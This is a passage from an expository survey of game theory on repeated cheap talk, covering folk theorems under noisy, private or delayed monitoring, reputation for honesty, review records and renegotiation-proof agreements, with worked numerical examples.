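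The sender fails the remaining test because swapping ω₁ and ω₂ in her reports leaves the distribution of public outcomes unchanged. The 1994 theorem therefore does not apply to this game as it stands. Its conclusion would also be false here, since the permutation inequality rules out some feasible and individually rational payoffs. The method of shifting payoffs still works for the payoffs that the inequality does not rule out, because there the sender has no incentive to make the undetectable swap.

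In the general proof, the players' promised future payoffs stay inside a smooth set, such as a disc, within the target set of payoff pairs. At the edge of the disc, the promised payoffs move along the tangent line, so one player's gain is a fixed multiple of the other's loss. These movements are of order 1 − δ, while the disc curves away from the tangent by an amount of order (1 − δ)², so very patient players can keep the promised payoffs inside the disc with almost no loss in payoff. Songzi Du later found a mistake in the proof of a lemma behind this step, and an *Erratum* gives a correct proof.

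The account scheme assumes that both players know the error rate. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010), in *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*, give conditions for a folk theorem when players are unsure how the signals depend on the actions, and even what the payoffs are. They look for strategies that remain optimal whatever the true relationship is.

### A signal that only the sender sees

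Suppose only the sender sees the signal and must report it to the receiver. If a bad report ends communication, she won't make one, because she would lose more than he would. Under the account scheme, a bad report earns her favours, so she would make one after every favour month. She will report honestly only if she expects the same future payoff whichever signal she reports.

In the three-state game, this requirement removes the entire benefit of the signal if every signal is possible after every action, and if the receiver's actions depend only on things both players know, such as past messages and public random numbers.

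Under these assumptions the sender learns nothing from the signal about what the receiver will do next, because she expects him to obey and can already predict his play from their shared history. Every response to a signal that she uses in equilibrium must therefore be worth the same to her. Suppose the receiver plays R whenever he should play M, and M whenever he should play R. Their payoffs in ω₁ and ω₂ mirror each other, so each month he gets what she would have got if he had obeyed. She sees more bad signals and may respond to them, but her responses are worth the same to her as those she would have made to good signals. The payoffs she expects therefore still average γ_S, and the receiver gets that average himself by swapping.

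He will refrain from doing so only if γ_R ≥ γ_S, and she will refrain from swapping reports only if γ_S ≥ γ_R. The two payoffs must therefore be equal, and neither can exceed 2/3. This holds at every δ, however the sender times her reports, and even if the signal is 99.9 percent accurate. Perfect observation is different because the receiver can infer what the sender saw from his own action, which he cannot do with certainty if there is any chance of a false alarm.

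#### Other witnesses and cross-checks

Olivier Compte, and separately Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima, proved folk theorems in 1998 for players who see private signals and report them publicly. According to Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, the conditions of these theorems can hold only if there are at least three players. With three players, a witness can report a breach without gaining or losing by it, because the third player receives what the offender loses. With only two, what the offender loses either goes to the witness, who then gains by reporting a breach, or is wasted. Reporting the signals in batches can reduce this waste, much as publishing them in batches does, but the argument from swapping in the three-state game still applies.

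McLean and colleagues make honest reporting easier by adding witnesses. If many players each receive a slightly noisy copy of the same signal and a mediator announces whatever the majority reports, one player's report rarely changes the announcement, so there is little to gain from lying. The mediator also occasionally singles out a player and rewards or punishes that player depending on how the report fits with the others. In *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (2023), the same three economists look for equilibria in which every deviation causes a definite loss, because equilibria that rest on indifference may not survive small changes in the game. When a sender is the only witness, her report alone determines the announcement, and there are no other reports to check it against.

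Awaya and Krishna need only two players, because each player's reports can be checked against the other's. In their equilibria, both players publicly report their own noisy signals every period, and punishment is more likely when the reports fit together badly. This works if the signals are strongly correlated when both players cooperate and less correlated when one of them cheats, because a cheater then doesn't know what to report. At a fixed δ, Awaya and Krishna find cases in which this communication yields higher payoffs than any equilibrium without it. In ordinary repeated games where every signal is public, communication adds nothing once the players have a public random number.

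The receiver gets no signal about his own actions, but he knows what he did. If he sometimes chose his action by a private coin toss and announced it after the sender reported her signal, the players could compare the two announcements. The swapping argument does not cover such equilibria, since his actions would no longer depend only on shared information. Awaya and Krishna cite a 2003 paper by Kandori in which reports about privately randomised actions weaken the conditions needed for a folk theorem. Nobody appears to have worked out whether such reports would help a sender who advises a receiver.

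#### Sugaya's theorem

*Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2011) has the strongest result on private signals for general repeated games. The folk theorem holds for almost all ways in which private signals can depend on actions, provided each player has enough possible signals. The players need neither messages nor a public random number. For two players with three actions each, nine possible signals per player are enough.

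Sugaya divides play into long phases. In each phase, a player follows either a generous or a harsh strategy toward the opponent, and is indifferent between the two when the phase begins. A player who has seen bad signals switches to the harsh strategy with higher probability. Since both strategies are optimal, players need no extra incentive to punish and don't have to guess what the opponent saw in earlier phases.

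Noisy signals are also more accurate when pooled over a long phase. In an example from *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya 2012), a good signal arrives on 60 percent of days if the opponent cooperates and on 30 percent if he doesn't. Over a year, that means about 219 good signals if he cooperates and about 110 if he doesn't, which are easy to tell apart. But if the opponent's own signals are correlated with these, he may learn during the year that enough good signals have already arrived, and stop cooperating. The players in the paper use cheap talk to deal with this problem, but Sugaya notes that honest reports are still hard to obtain because no signal proves that a player lied.

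His theorems do not carry over directly to sender-receiver games because they need each player's actions to be statistically identifiable from someone else's signals, and the sender's swaps cannot be detected from her messages. Also, many equilibria with private signals depend on exact indifference, which holds only at a particular δ. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) examines strategies that remain optimal at every δ close enough to 1. In a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, such strategies never improve on repeating an equilibrium of the single round if the players' private signals are independent conditional on the actions.

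### Actions that look alike

A sender may see some of the receiver's choices exactly but be unable to tell others apart. An adviser may know whether her client bought shares, for example, but not which ones. Ehud Lehrer studied games with such partly observable actions around 1990, for players who do not discount the future. In these games, a deviation that the other player cannot detect must be unprofitable in itself, because no threat can deter it.

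Among actions the sender cannot tell apart, the receiver plays the one that is his best reply to his current belief. This applies to all his actions when the sender observes nothing about them.

In the three-state game, suppose the sender can see only whether the receiver played L. She can't tell M from R, and the receiver is tempted to swap those two, so the 2/3 bound for a blind sender still applies. If she can instead see only whether he played M, she notices whenever he swaps M and R. He could still play L instead of R unnoticed, but he would never gain from it. Seeing only whether he played M is therefore as good as seeing every action, and she can approach a payoff of 1.

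Occasional inspections can also replace constant observation. Suppose a public audit reveals the receiver's action with probability p each month and never makes a mistake. Only a proven breach leads to babbling, so an obedient receiver never suffers it. With λ = 3/4 he obeys if

(1 − δ) ≤ δp/6.

With an audit every month, this requires δ ≥ 6/7, as with full observation. With an audit one month in ten, it requires δ ≥ 0.984, but the payoffs are still 5/6 for the sender and 1/2 for the receiver. Missed breaches therefore require more patient players but don't lower payoffs, whereas false alarms lower payoffs whenever the players respond to them by babbling. In *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Observation Costs*, Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi study players who decide whether to pay for better information about what the others did.

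### Actions that come to light late

Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, study signals that arrive after a delay. If no signal takes more than K periods, the players can divide the game into K + 1 *threads*. For example, if they play monthly and signals take at most eleven months, there are twelve threads, one for each calendar month, and what happens in January affects only later Januaries. By the next round of a thread, all the signals from its earlier rounds have arrived. Each thread is therefore a repeated game without delays, but with the lower discount factor δ^(K+1) instead of δ. Any payoffs that the players can sustain without delays at all sufficiently high discount factors can also be sustained with delays if δ is high enough.

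For the λ scheme with λ = 3/4, twelve threads require δ¹² ≥ 6/7, or δ ≥ 0.987. A single agreement, under which a breach ends all advice as soon as the sender learns of it, requires slightly less patience. The receiver can disobey for eleven more months before she finds out, but he risks more, and he obeys if δ is at least about 0.978. In either case, the delay leaves both players' payoffs unchanged.

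Fudenberg and colleagues proved their theorem for general repeated games. Their argument applies directly to sender-receiver games if the state is independent across periods. If the state is persistent, the threads are no longer separate, because what the receiver learns about it in one thread also helps him in the others.

The theorem also requires each signal to show which period it refers to and to arrive within the time limit. If some signals may never arrive, a player cannot be sure what the other has seen, and the delay creates private information. Fudenberg and colleagues still obtain folk theorems in two such cases. In the first, there are two players, and any signal that arrives is almost perfect. In the second, the players would see the same noisy signal but at different times, and they exchange messages about what they have seen. If the messages disagree, they go back to playing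 an equilibrium of the one-round game.

### Patience against precision

Classical folk theorems fix the quality of the signals and then let δ approach 1. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, let both vary. They show that in any equilibrium, and for any deviation,

gain from deviating ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance ).

The gain is what the player would earn on average from the deviation, ignoring any later response. *Detectability* measures how much the deviation changes the signals' probabilities. It is the average squared change in a signal's probability, relative to that probability under obedience. The variance measures how much the player's own payoff varies from period to period.

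The inequality holds because only changes in future payoffs can deter a deviation. If a player's actions barely affect the signals, his future payoffs must vary a great deal with the signals to deter him. But these future payoffs are averages of payoffs in later periods, so they cannot vary more than those payoffs allow. The bound applies whether the signals are public or private, and even if they go only to a mediator.

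The proof uses only one player's incentives, so it also works for a receiver who gets advice about independent states. For a signal with error rate ε, the detectability of disobeying in a favour month is (1 − 2ε)²/(ε(1 − ε)). The receiver's payoffs in the three-state game are always 0 or 1, so their variance is at most 1/4. For him to obey in favour months that make up half of all months, as they do at λ = 3/4, the players need

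δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2ε(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)².

With an error rate of 10 percent, this condition rules out almost nothing. At 45 percent it requires δ ≥ 0.980, and at 49 percent δ ≥ 0.9992. Near 50 percent, where the signal is little better than a coin toss, halving the gap between the error rate and 50 percent roughly quadruples the required δ/(1 − δ).

Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a partial converse. If detectability is large enough relative to 1 − δ, patient players can sustain nearly all payoffs that are better for everyone than the single-round equilibria. This result requires public signals, none of them extremely rare, and in its simplest form it also requires a separate, independent signal of each player's action. The gap between the two results can be wide. In a prisoner's dilemma where the players move very often, getting within 0.1 of full cooperation requires detectability of at least 2(1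 − δ), while the construction in their proof works once detectability is about 340(1 − δ).

Their analysis also shows why more frequent meetings may not help. If the players meet twice as often, they discount less between meetings. But if the signal comes from a continuous stream of noisy data, each meeting produces half as much evidence, so the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ stays about the same.

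Noise also slows the convergence of equilibrium payoffs to their limit as players become more patient. Hörner and Takahashi (2016), in *How Fast Do Equilibrium Payoff Sets Converge in Repeated Games?*, show that with perfect observation, sufficiently patient players can exactly attain any limit payoffs that give everyone strictly more than the minmax. With noisy public signals, the distance to the limit generally shrinks only at the rate √(1 − δ), so cutting it to a tenth requires cutting 1 − δ to a hundredth. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025) find that hiding the signals from the players cannot improve on this rate by more than a factor of order √(−log(1 − δ)), if the signals allow payoffs to move between players. That factor grows very slowly as δ approaches 1, so batches and long reviews have limited value for patient players.

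Meng derived matching rates for repeated sender-receiver games. The loss is of order √(1 − δ) where the frontier of the payoff set has a kink and of order 1 − δ where it is smoothly curved. Meng's result does not cover a sender who observes the receiver's actions with noise.

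## What changes when the receiver can check past advice against the truth?

A receiver who later learns the true states can catch lies that counting messages would not reveal, such as calling one bad project good and one good project bad. The truth-telling condition that limits a sender without feedback therefore no longer binds. But even exact feedback often fails to give the sender her commitment payoff, because the rule she would commit to usually mixes truth with lies, and the receiver cannot tell from the record whether the rule allowed a particular lie.

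### Why an exact record is not enough

Best and Quigley illustrate the problem with a seller who meets a new buyer every month. One product in three is good, the price is fixed, and the seller earns 1 from every sale. The buyer gains 1 from a good product and loses 1 on a bad one, so he buys only if he thinks the product is at least as likely to be good as bad. Each buyer meets the seller only once, so no promise about the future can influence him. But he sees every past recommendation and the true quality of every past product.

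If the game lasted only one month, the seller would recommend everything and nobody would buy. Honest advice would give each side 1/3 on average. If the seller could commit to a recommendation policy in advance, she would recommend every good product and half of the bad ones. Two thirds of her products would then be recommended, and half of those would be good, so on average she would earn 2/3 and the buyers would earn nothing.

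The record can support honesty. If buyers stop believing her after one false recommendation, a lie gains her 1 today and loses her 1/3 in every later month, so she tells the truth if δ ≥ 3/4. An early 2017 draft of *Persuasion for the long run* explains most plainly why she can't earn more than this. Suppose that in some months she recommends bad products with a probability between 0 and 1, and buyers follow her advice. She must then be indifferent between recommending a bad product and admitting that it is bad. So she would earn just as much if she admitted it every time and sold only good products, which brings her at most 1/3. In any equilibrium that includes lies, the punishment for each lie must therefore exactly cancel its gain, and the punishment also hurts the buyers, who lose useful advice while it lasts.

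The December 2017 draft generalises this to any sender whose payoff depends only on the receiver's action. Let v(m) be her payoff from the receiver's response to message m. If she is patient, the most she can earn is

max Σ μ(ω) × [the lowest v(m) among the messages she sends in state ω],

where the maximum runs over all rules for sending messages, and receivers respond optimally to the rule. Under commitment, the average v(m) in each state replaces the lowest. Apart from knife-edge cases, the two maxima agree only if the best rule under commitment sends a single message in each state. The think tank's best rule does not, because it recommends reform 2 one third of the time when reform 1 is good. With an exact record and a succession of lawmakers who each decide once, it can earn 3/2 by being honest, but not the 5/3 it would earn under commitment.

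Noisy feedback lowers the payoff further. If buyers' reviews are right 90 percent of the time, a false recommendation brings a bad review nine times in ten, so the seller must lose 1/0.9, or about 1.11, sales per bad review to be deterred. An honest recommendation still draws a mistaken bad review one time in ten, so she loses about 0.11 sales on average for each one she makes. This reduces her payoff from 0.33 to about 0.30.

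### A coin under a cup and a coarse rating

Nobody can verify the seller's randomisation. Best and Quigley's draft solves this problem with a device they call a *coin and cup*. Each month the seller shakes a coin under a cup and looks at the result, which the buyer can't yet see. She always recommends a good product, but recommends a bad one only if the coin shows heads. The buyer lifts the cup after he has decided whether to buy, and the result is recorded along with the product's quality.

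The recommendation is still right half of the time, so the buyer follows it. Later buyers can tell an allowed lie from a breach, because a bad product recommended on tails proves that the seller broke the rule. A seller who follows the rule is therefore never punished, and she earns the full 2/3 if δ ≥ 0.6. A *commitment scheme* from cryptography could replace the coin. It fixes a hidden value that its owner can reveal later but cannot change.

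The coin also helps when reviews are noisy, since buyers can disregard bad reviews from months when the coin showed heads. With reviews that are 90 percent accurate, the coin raises the seller's payoff from 0.30 to about 0.65, close to the 0.67 she would earn under commitment.

A website can close the remaining gap by showing buyers less detail about past reviews. The published version of *Persuasion for the long run* finds that coarse summary statistics can support, without costly punishment, any communication equilibrium that the sender prefers to one-shot cheap talk, including Bayesian persuasion. In an example from the 2017 draft, the site rates the seller "good" for a long run of reviews and then counts the bad ones. If there are few enough, she keeps the rating for another run. Otherwise, her rating turns "bad" for a fixed period in which buyers ignore her.

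Over a long run, random errors in the reviews mostly cancel out, so a seller who keeps to the rule seldom fails the test. But the test also leaves her some slack, so at certain points she may know she can recommend every product and still pass. A buyer who saw the whole history would recognise these points and refuse to buy. If he sees only the recommendation "good" and doesn't know when the next test is due, he can judge her only by her average accuracy, and he follows her advice as long as slightly more than half of the products she recommends are good.

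The site therefore has to commit to hiding part of the record, though it can publish the full history after each run so anyone can check what it did. It also affects how the gains are split by choosing how many bad reviews to tolerate. If it tolerates barely more than honest mistakes would produce, the buyers and the seller each get about 1/3, but if it tolerates bad reviews after nearly half of all recommendations, the seller gets nearly 2/3 and the buyers get almost nothing.

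Best and Quigley relate the theory to a 2002 rule from the US National Association of Securities Dealers that required brokerages to disclose the overall distribution of their recommendations. The share of "buy" recommendations fell almost at once from 60 percent to 51 percent and reached 42 percent the next year, while prices began to respond more strongly to "buy" recommendations. One would expect this pattern if publishing the distribution limits exaggeration, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the rule's effect from other changes in the industry.

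All these devices avoid waste by holding the sender accountable for lies, either on average or after the fact. Jain's quotas do something similar without feedback, but they need a long-lived receiver who will sometimes act slightly against his interest. Hard evidence can also substitute for feedback. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the sender can disclose verifiable results of experiments, and she sometimes obtains the commitment payoff even though the receiver doesn't know how many experiments she could run.

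### An expert who is sometimes honestly wrong

In Fonseca's model, an expert advises a funding agency. Unlike the seller, who knew the quality of her products, the expert has only a signal of a project's quality, which is correct with probability p. A project is good with probability q. The agency gains 1 from funding a good project, loses 1 from funding a bad one, and can commit in advance to how it will treat the expert. The expert puts weight λ on the agency's payoff and weight 1 − λ on getting the project funded, whatever its quality.

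Suppose p = 0.9 and q = 0.5. If the agency saw the signals itself, it would fund every project with a favourable signal. Half of all projects have one, and each of these is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, so the agency's payoff would be 0.4. This payoff is the *first-best*, and in general it equals p + q − 1.

After an unfavourable signal, the project still has a 10 percent chance of being good. Getting it funded is worth 0.1 + 0.9(1 − 2λ) = 1 − 1.8λ to the expert. If λ is at least 5/9, or about 0.56, this is zero or less, and the agency can simply follow her advice. The general threshold is

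λ̄ = (1 − κ) / (2p(1 − q)), where κ = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Here κ is the probability of a favourable signal. The paper labels it the signal's accuracy, but the accuracy is p.

Fonseca proves that below the threshold, no policy achieves the first-best exactly unless p = 1. To achieve it, the agency would have to follow every recommendation, however bad the expert's record, because an honest expert could have the same record through bad luck. But an expert who knows that the agency will always follow her has no reason to reject anything.

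#### Randomised exclusion

Fonseca's remedy is to follow the expert until a project she recommended turns out bad. The agency then excludes her for ever with probability ε, and from that point it funds nothing. The smallest ε that keeps her honest is

ε = ((1 − δ)/δ) × 2p(λ̄ − λ) / (q(2p − 1)).

For an expert who cares only about funding (λ = 0), this probability is 2.5(1 − δ)/δ in the example, which is at most 1 when δ ≥ 5/7 (about 0.71). At δ = 0.9, a failed project leads to exclusion 28 percent of the time, and an honest expert lasts 72 months on average. At δ = 0.99, the figures are 2.5 percent and about 790 months.

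The agency's payoff is about 0.356 in both cases. A lie gains the expert 1 and ends in failure nine times in ten, so to deter lying, each failure must reduce her payoff by 1/0.9. An honest recommendation fails one time in ten, so she loses on average 1/9 of what it brings in. Exclusion stops the agency's gains along with the expert's, so the agency loses the same fraction of its 0.4. This payoff does not depend on δ, which cancels out when the formula for ε is substituted into the formula for the payoff, although Fonseca states that the payoff rises with δ. Greater patience makes exclusion rarer but increases the loss from each exclusion. A more accurate signal does raise the agency's payoff. When p = 1, every failure proves a lie, so the agency can exclude the expert after the first one and still achieve the first-best if δ ≥ 1/(1 + q), which is 2/3 here.

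#### Is exclusion the best policy?

Fonseca's main theorem states that no other policy does better at any δ above the threshold. That can't be right for very patient players, because a *discounted quota* then gives the agency more. Suppose λ = 0 and the agency promises the expert an average funding rate W, which starts at 0.5. It follows her advice and updates the promise:

- after it funds a project, W becomes (W − (1 − δ))/δ;
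- after it rejects one, W becomes W/δ.

The expert's total payoff is W whatever she reports, so she has no reason to lie. When W gets too close to 0 or 1 to be updated again, the agency stops listening and funds each project with probability W, which gives it an average payoff of zero. This happens late enough that the agency's overall average payoff is at least 0.37 at δ = 0.99 and at least 0.39 at δ = 0.999. Both exceed 0.356, without the agency having to learn whether any project was good.

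Best and Quigley point out, however, that a discounted quota depends on knowing δ exactly, since a sender slightly less patient than expected would recommend everything. Under exclusion, the agency can allow for such an error by setting ε a little higher. If λ lies between 0 and 0.56, the expert would rather have a promising project funded than a poor one, so an ordinary quota test also works and tolerates small errors. That test brings the agency's payoff close to 0.4, but only with long blocks and very patient players. With feedback on quality, the agency can discipline an expert at δ = 0.75, where long blocks are useless.

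Exclusion also depends on the agency's commitment, because once it has dismissed a competent expert, both would gain by starting again. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* shows that agreements the two would not want to renegotiate give the receiver a payoff well below its best.

### When the receiver is unsure whom he faces

So far, the receivers have known the sender's preferences. If they are unsure of these preferences, a lie also changes what they believe about her, and this can deter lying with much less waste.

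*Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) studies a sender such as a health authority that warns the public about infection risk. The risk is high in, say, a quarter of all periods. People want to take precautions only when the risk is high, while the authority always wants them to. Everyone later sees the warnings and the true risk. As with the seller, an authority whose preferences are known can get at most its payoff from honesty, 0.25. If it could commit to a warning policy, it would get 0.5 by also issuing false alarms in a third of the low-risk periods.

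Suppose the public thinks the authority might be a *behavioural type*, which mechanically issues false alarms at a fixed rate just below one third. A very patient strategic authority can imitate this type, so Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's 1992 theorem on reputation implies that it earns nearly 0.5 in every equilibrium. Mathevet and colleagues examine how the strategic authority behaves in its best equilibrium.

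- With a very high reputation, it warns in every period, and people still comply.
- With a middling reputation, it mixes. An honest all-clear raises its reputation and a false alarm lowers it, by just enough to offset the immediate gain from the alarm. Nothing goes to waste, because the authority continues with the best equilibrium available at its new reputation.
- With a low reputation, this movement is too weak a deterrent, and a false alarm must also lead to a worse equilibrium.

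The strategic authority issues false alarms more often than the behavioural type, so its reputation tends to zero in the long run. If the two types' false-alarm rates are close, the decline is so slow that a patient authority loses little. If the behavioural type raises false alarms in only 20 percent of safe periods, the decline is faster, and the authority's best payoff approaches about 0.45 as δ approaches 1. This account of behaviour relies on regularities that Mathevet and colleagues found by computation and then assumed, but the guarantee of nearly 0.5 does not.

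A reputation for nearly ideal conduct can nevertheless help the authority less than a reputation for more honest conduct. If the behavioural type's false-alarm rate is very close to the ideal of one third, the public can barely distinguish it from the strategic authority, so each honest all-clear adds almost nothing to the authority's reputation. At any fixed δ, if the rate is close enough to one third, the authority gets little more than 0.25 unless its reputation is already extremely high. At δ = 0.9 and δ = 0.95, the authority does better at most reputations when the type raises false alarms 20 percent of the time than when it raises them 30 percent of the time.

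#### Private costs of lying

The behavioural type is a strong assumption, since it follows a random rule for ever regardless of its interests. *Repeated communication with private lying costs* (Pei, 2023) drops this assumption. Every type of sender acts in her own interest and incurs a psychological cost c whenever her recommendation is false. She gains 1 from persuading the receiver, and c is always less than 1, so every type is tempted to lie. Only she knows her c. Each receiver acts once and sees all past states and recommendations.

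If the receivers knew her cost, she could earn at most her payoff from honesty, μ, the prior probability of the good state. When they don't know it, the highest payoff that a very patient sender with cost c can reach is

μ × [1 + (c₁ − c)/(2μ + c₁(1 − 2μ))],

where c₁ is the highest cost that receivers consider possible. With μ = 0.25, a sender who doesn't mind lying can earn 0.42 if c₁ = 0.5 and 0.49 if c₁ = 0.9, against a commitment payoff of 0.5. The sender with the highest cost gets only 0.25, because there is nobody more trustworthy for her to imitate.

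The earlier argument against mixing fails here because two types of sender can behave differently after the same history. Receivers trust a recommendation if the high-cost type is honest often enough, and the low-cost type can exploit this by lying more often. Each lie makes her look more like a low-cost type, so she has to alternate between lying and rebuilding her reputation.

The formula gives the sender's payoff in her best equilibrium, and she may do worse in others. Pei also shows that very scrupulous types can prevent this equilibrium if the sender can only recommend actions and cannot describe herself. If one type would never lie, other types with high lying costs can secure the honest payoff by imitating her, and less scrupulous types can no longer pass for them. Pei presents the result as a proof of concept because it covers only this two-state, two-action game.

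#### A reputation for keeping one's word

In *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020), the sender announces her own intended action. For example, each month a firm privately learns its costs, tells a new customer what quality it intends to supply, and then chooses the quality. Later customers see only whether the firm kept its word. The firm may be an honest type, which chooses its announcements strategically but always abides by them.

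In one example, a firm can earn 1 by promising and delivering high quality when costs are low. When costs are high, it does best to announce low quality and make no sale, which earns it 0. If costs are low 60 percent of the time, its target is an average payoff of 0.6. A firm with a reputation for always supplying high quality may earn only 0.2, because it must supply it even when costs are high. A reputation for honesty lets the firm announce low quality at those times instead.

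A patient firm earns nearly 0.6 in every equilibrium if each quality level is occasionally the only one it can supply. If it can always choose its quality freely, it earns nothing in some equilibria, because customers take a promise of high quality as a sign of dishonesty and even an honest firm avoids making one.

| Model | What later receivers see | Why they might trust the sender | What a patient sender can earn |
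|---|---|---|---|
| Best and Quigley, full record | All messages and states | Fear of losing credibility | The commitment payoff only if the best rule never mixes |
| Best and Quigley, coarse record | Summary statistics | A good rating | The commitment payoff |
| Mathevet and colleagues | All messages and states | She may be a behavioural type | Nearly the commitment payoff in every equilibrium, if that type is nearly ideal |
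| Pei | All messages and states | She may dislike lying | Close to the commitment payoff in the best equilibrium, if the highest cost is near 1 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | Whether she kept her word | She may be honest | At least the payoff from committing to one action in each situation, given some doubt about what she can do |

### Payments in place of threats

Threats of silence destroy value for both players, but payments can discipline a sender while keeping that value within the relationship. Anton Kolotilin and Hongyi Li's *Relational communication* (2021), which Fonseca cites as the counterpart with voluntary transfers, studies a long-lived sender and receiver who can pay each other but cannot sign a contract. The sender's payments signal what she knows, and payments also motivate the receiver's decisions. The players can always sustain full disclosure, but they sometimes do better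 if the sender is vague about extreme states, where the receiver is most tempted to break the agreement.

Payments can recover the value lost in the school example. When the school could not see whom the employer hired, it stayed honest only because each pass put the relationship at risk, and at best it averaged 0.3 and the employer 0.15. If the school instead pays him 1 with every pass, and he ignores any pass that comes without the money, it gains nothing by placing a weak graduate, so it passes only strong ones. It still averages 0.3, but the employer averages 0.6 because he receives both the fees and the benefit of good hires. He could return half of this as a monthly retainer of 0.3, which would give the school 0.6 and leave him 0.3, exactly what honest advice is worth to each. If he stopped paying the retainer, the school would notice at once and could stop advising him, even though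 it never sees his hiring decisions.

### Checking the sender and watching the receiver

The two forms of monitoring help different senders. The table shows the highest payoff a patient sender can earn or approach when states are independent. In the first column, the sender sees the actions of a long-lived receiver who never learns the states. In the other two columns, each receiver acts once and sees an exact record.

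| Sender | Sees actions, no feedback on states | Exact record | Exact record and coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| School | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Think tank | 7/4 | 3/2 | 5/3 |
| Dealer | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Three-state game | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The used-car dealer gained nothing from watching her buyer, but a record of quality lets buyers see if she sells bad cars and keeps good ones. If they stop trusting her after one bad car, she sells only good ones as long as δ is at least 0.87, and her payoff doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. The think tank earns more by watching the lawmaker, because it can then ask him for decisions he would not otherwise make, and a record of its own honesty does not let it do that.

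The two forms of monitoring split between them the triangle of payoffs that the ordinary folk theorem would allow in the three-state game. When the sender sees the receiver's actions but the receiver gets no feedback, the players can reach only the half in which the sender earns at least as much as the receiver.

If the receiver learns the true state afterward but the sender can't see his actions, the attainable payoffs are the opposite half of the triangle. He then never expects less than she does, and he can catch her if she swaps her reports of ω₁ and ω₂. Suppose a public coin toss decides each month whether she reveals the state fully or says only whether it is ω₀. She averages 1/2 and he averages 5/6. When she must reveal the state fully, a swap would gain her 1 that month, but he would discover it and she would get only 1/3 a month from then on, so she stays honest if δ ≥ 6/7. If she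 also sees his actions, sufficiently patient players can get close to every point of the triangle.

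## Would players reach these equilibria and keep to them?

A folk theorem does not predict which of the sustainable payoffs the players will get. Most of the equilibria described so far rely on the threat of babbling. Babbling hurts both players, so after a breach they might agree not to carry out the threat. The theorems also allow so many equilibria that two people who have just met may not settle on the same one. In laboratory experiments, people who cannot discuss how to share the gains from honest advice mostly fail to obtain them.

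### Agreements that survive renegotiation

Suppose the earlier seller, whose products are good one time in three, now faces the same buyer every month. As before, the buyer's threat to ignore her for ever after one lie keeps her honest if she is patient, and each of them averages 1/3. But once she has lied, carrying out the threat gives both of them 0 for ever, when they could each average 1/3 by starting again. If she expects the buyer to agree to start again, the threat does little to deter her from lying.

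Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin proposed a test for such threats in 1989, which the babbling threat fails. An equilibrium is *weakly renegotiation-proof* if no continuation it prescribes is strictly worse for both players than one it prescribes after a different history.

*Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* applies the test to repeated advice about independent states, when both players can check each other's conduct after every round. Its equilibria have three phases: normal play, a punishment for the sender and a punishment for the receiver. In each punishment, the player who did not cheat does at least as well as in normal play, and so has no wish to call it off. A version for the seller and her buyer could look like this, with public random numbers settling the percentages:

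| Phase | Seller | Buyer | Payoffs per month (seller, buyer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Reports honestly | Buys every good product and 30 percent of bad ones | 0.53, 0.13 |
| After a breach by the seller | Reports honestly | Buys 45 percent of good products and no bad ones | 0.15, 0.15 |
| After a breach by the buyer | Recommends every good product and 40 percent of bad ones | Buys whatever she recommends | 0.60, 0.07 |

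At δ = 0.95, each time the seller admits during her punishment that a product is bad, the players return to the normal phase with probability 0.3. The buyer's punishment is permanent. With these punishments, neither player can gain by deviating in any phase, and moving from one phase to another would always hurt one of them.

The buyer secures this stability by knowingly buying some bad products, which lowers his payoff. Some loss is unavoidable. Let v_S and v_R be the payoffs of the seller and the buyer in normal play. To punish her, he buys only a share h of the products she recommends, which earns him at most h/3 even if she is honest. He will carry out the punishment only if h/3 is at least v_R. She can still get h by recommending everything, so the punishment hurts her only if h is below v_S. Together, these conditions imply v_R < v_S/3. The two payoffs add up to at most 2/3, so the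 buyer gets less than 1/6, which is half of what honest advice is worth to him.

His share depends on how often the two disagree. By Kivinen and Kuzmics's formula for this game, he can keep up to two thirds of the gain from honest advice if half of all products are good, but only 18 percent if a tenth are. Under the ordinary folk theorem, he could keep nearly all of it in either case.

Their main theorem generalises this to any game in which the receiver has a single best action in each state, a different one for each, and the sender would sometimes prefer him to take one of the others. In every weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium of such a game, the receiver's payoff falls short of his best payoff by at least a fixed amount, however patient the players are. If he were getting almost his best payoff, any punishment he was willing to carry out would also have to give him almost his best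 payoff. During the punishment, the sender would therefore have to be honest, and the receiver follow her advice, almost always. But she can gain by lying when he believes her, so this would not punish her.

The theorem fails if the receiver can hurt the sender without lowering his own payoff. In one of the paper's examples, he is indifferent between two actions in each state, one of which is very bad for her. Because he can threaten to take that action, an equilibrium in which she advises him honestly and he fully exploits her advice survives renegotiation.

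The receiver's loss varies considerably between settings. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's standard cheap-talk model, the sender's ideal action exceeds the receiver's by a fixed bias. In an efficient agreement that survives renegotiation, the receiver shifts his action towards the sender's ideal, but by less than half of the bias. A larger bias lowers his best payoff, but he can keep about 80 percent of what honest advice is worth to him, however large the bias gets.

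Efficient compromises of this kind usually exist. Evans and Maskin showed in 1989 that almost every finite repeated game has an efficient equilibrium that is weakly renegotiation-proof, and Kivinen and Kuzmics note that the proof also works within the class of cheap-talk games. However, permanent babbling is also weakly renegotiation-proof, because it prescribes the same continuation after every history, so the agreement contains nothing better for the players to switch to. The test therefore rules out some attractive equilibria but not the worst one. Stricter versions exist, but in some games no equilibrium satisfies them.

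### Renegotiation when the players see less

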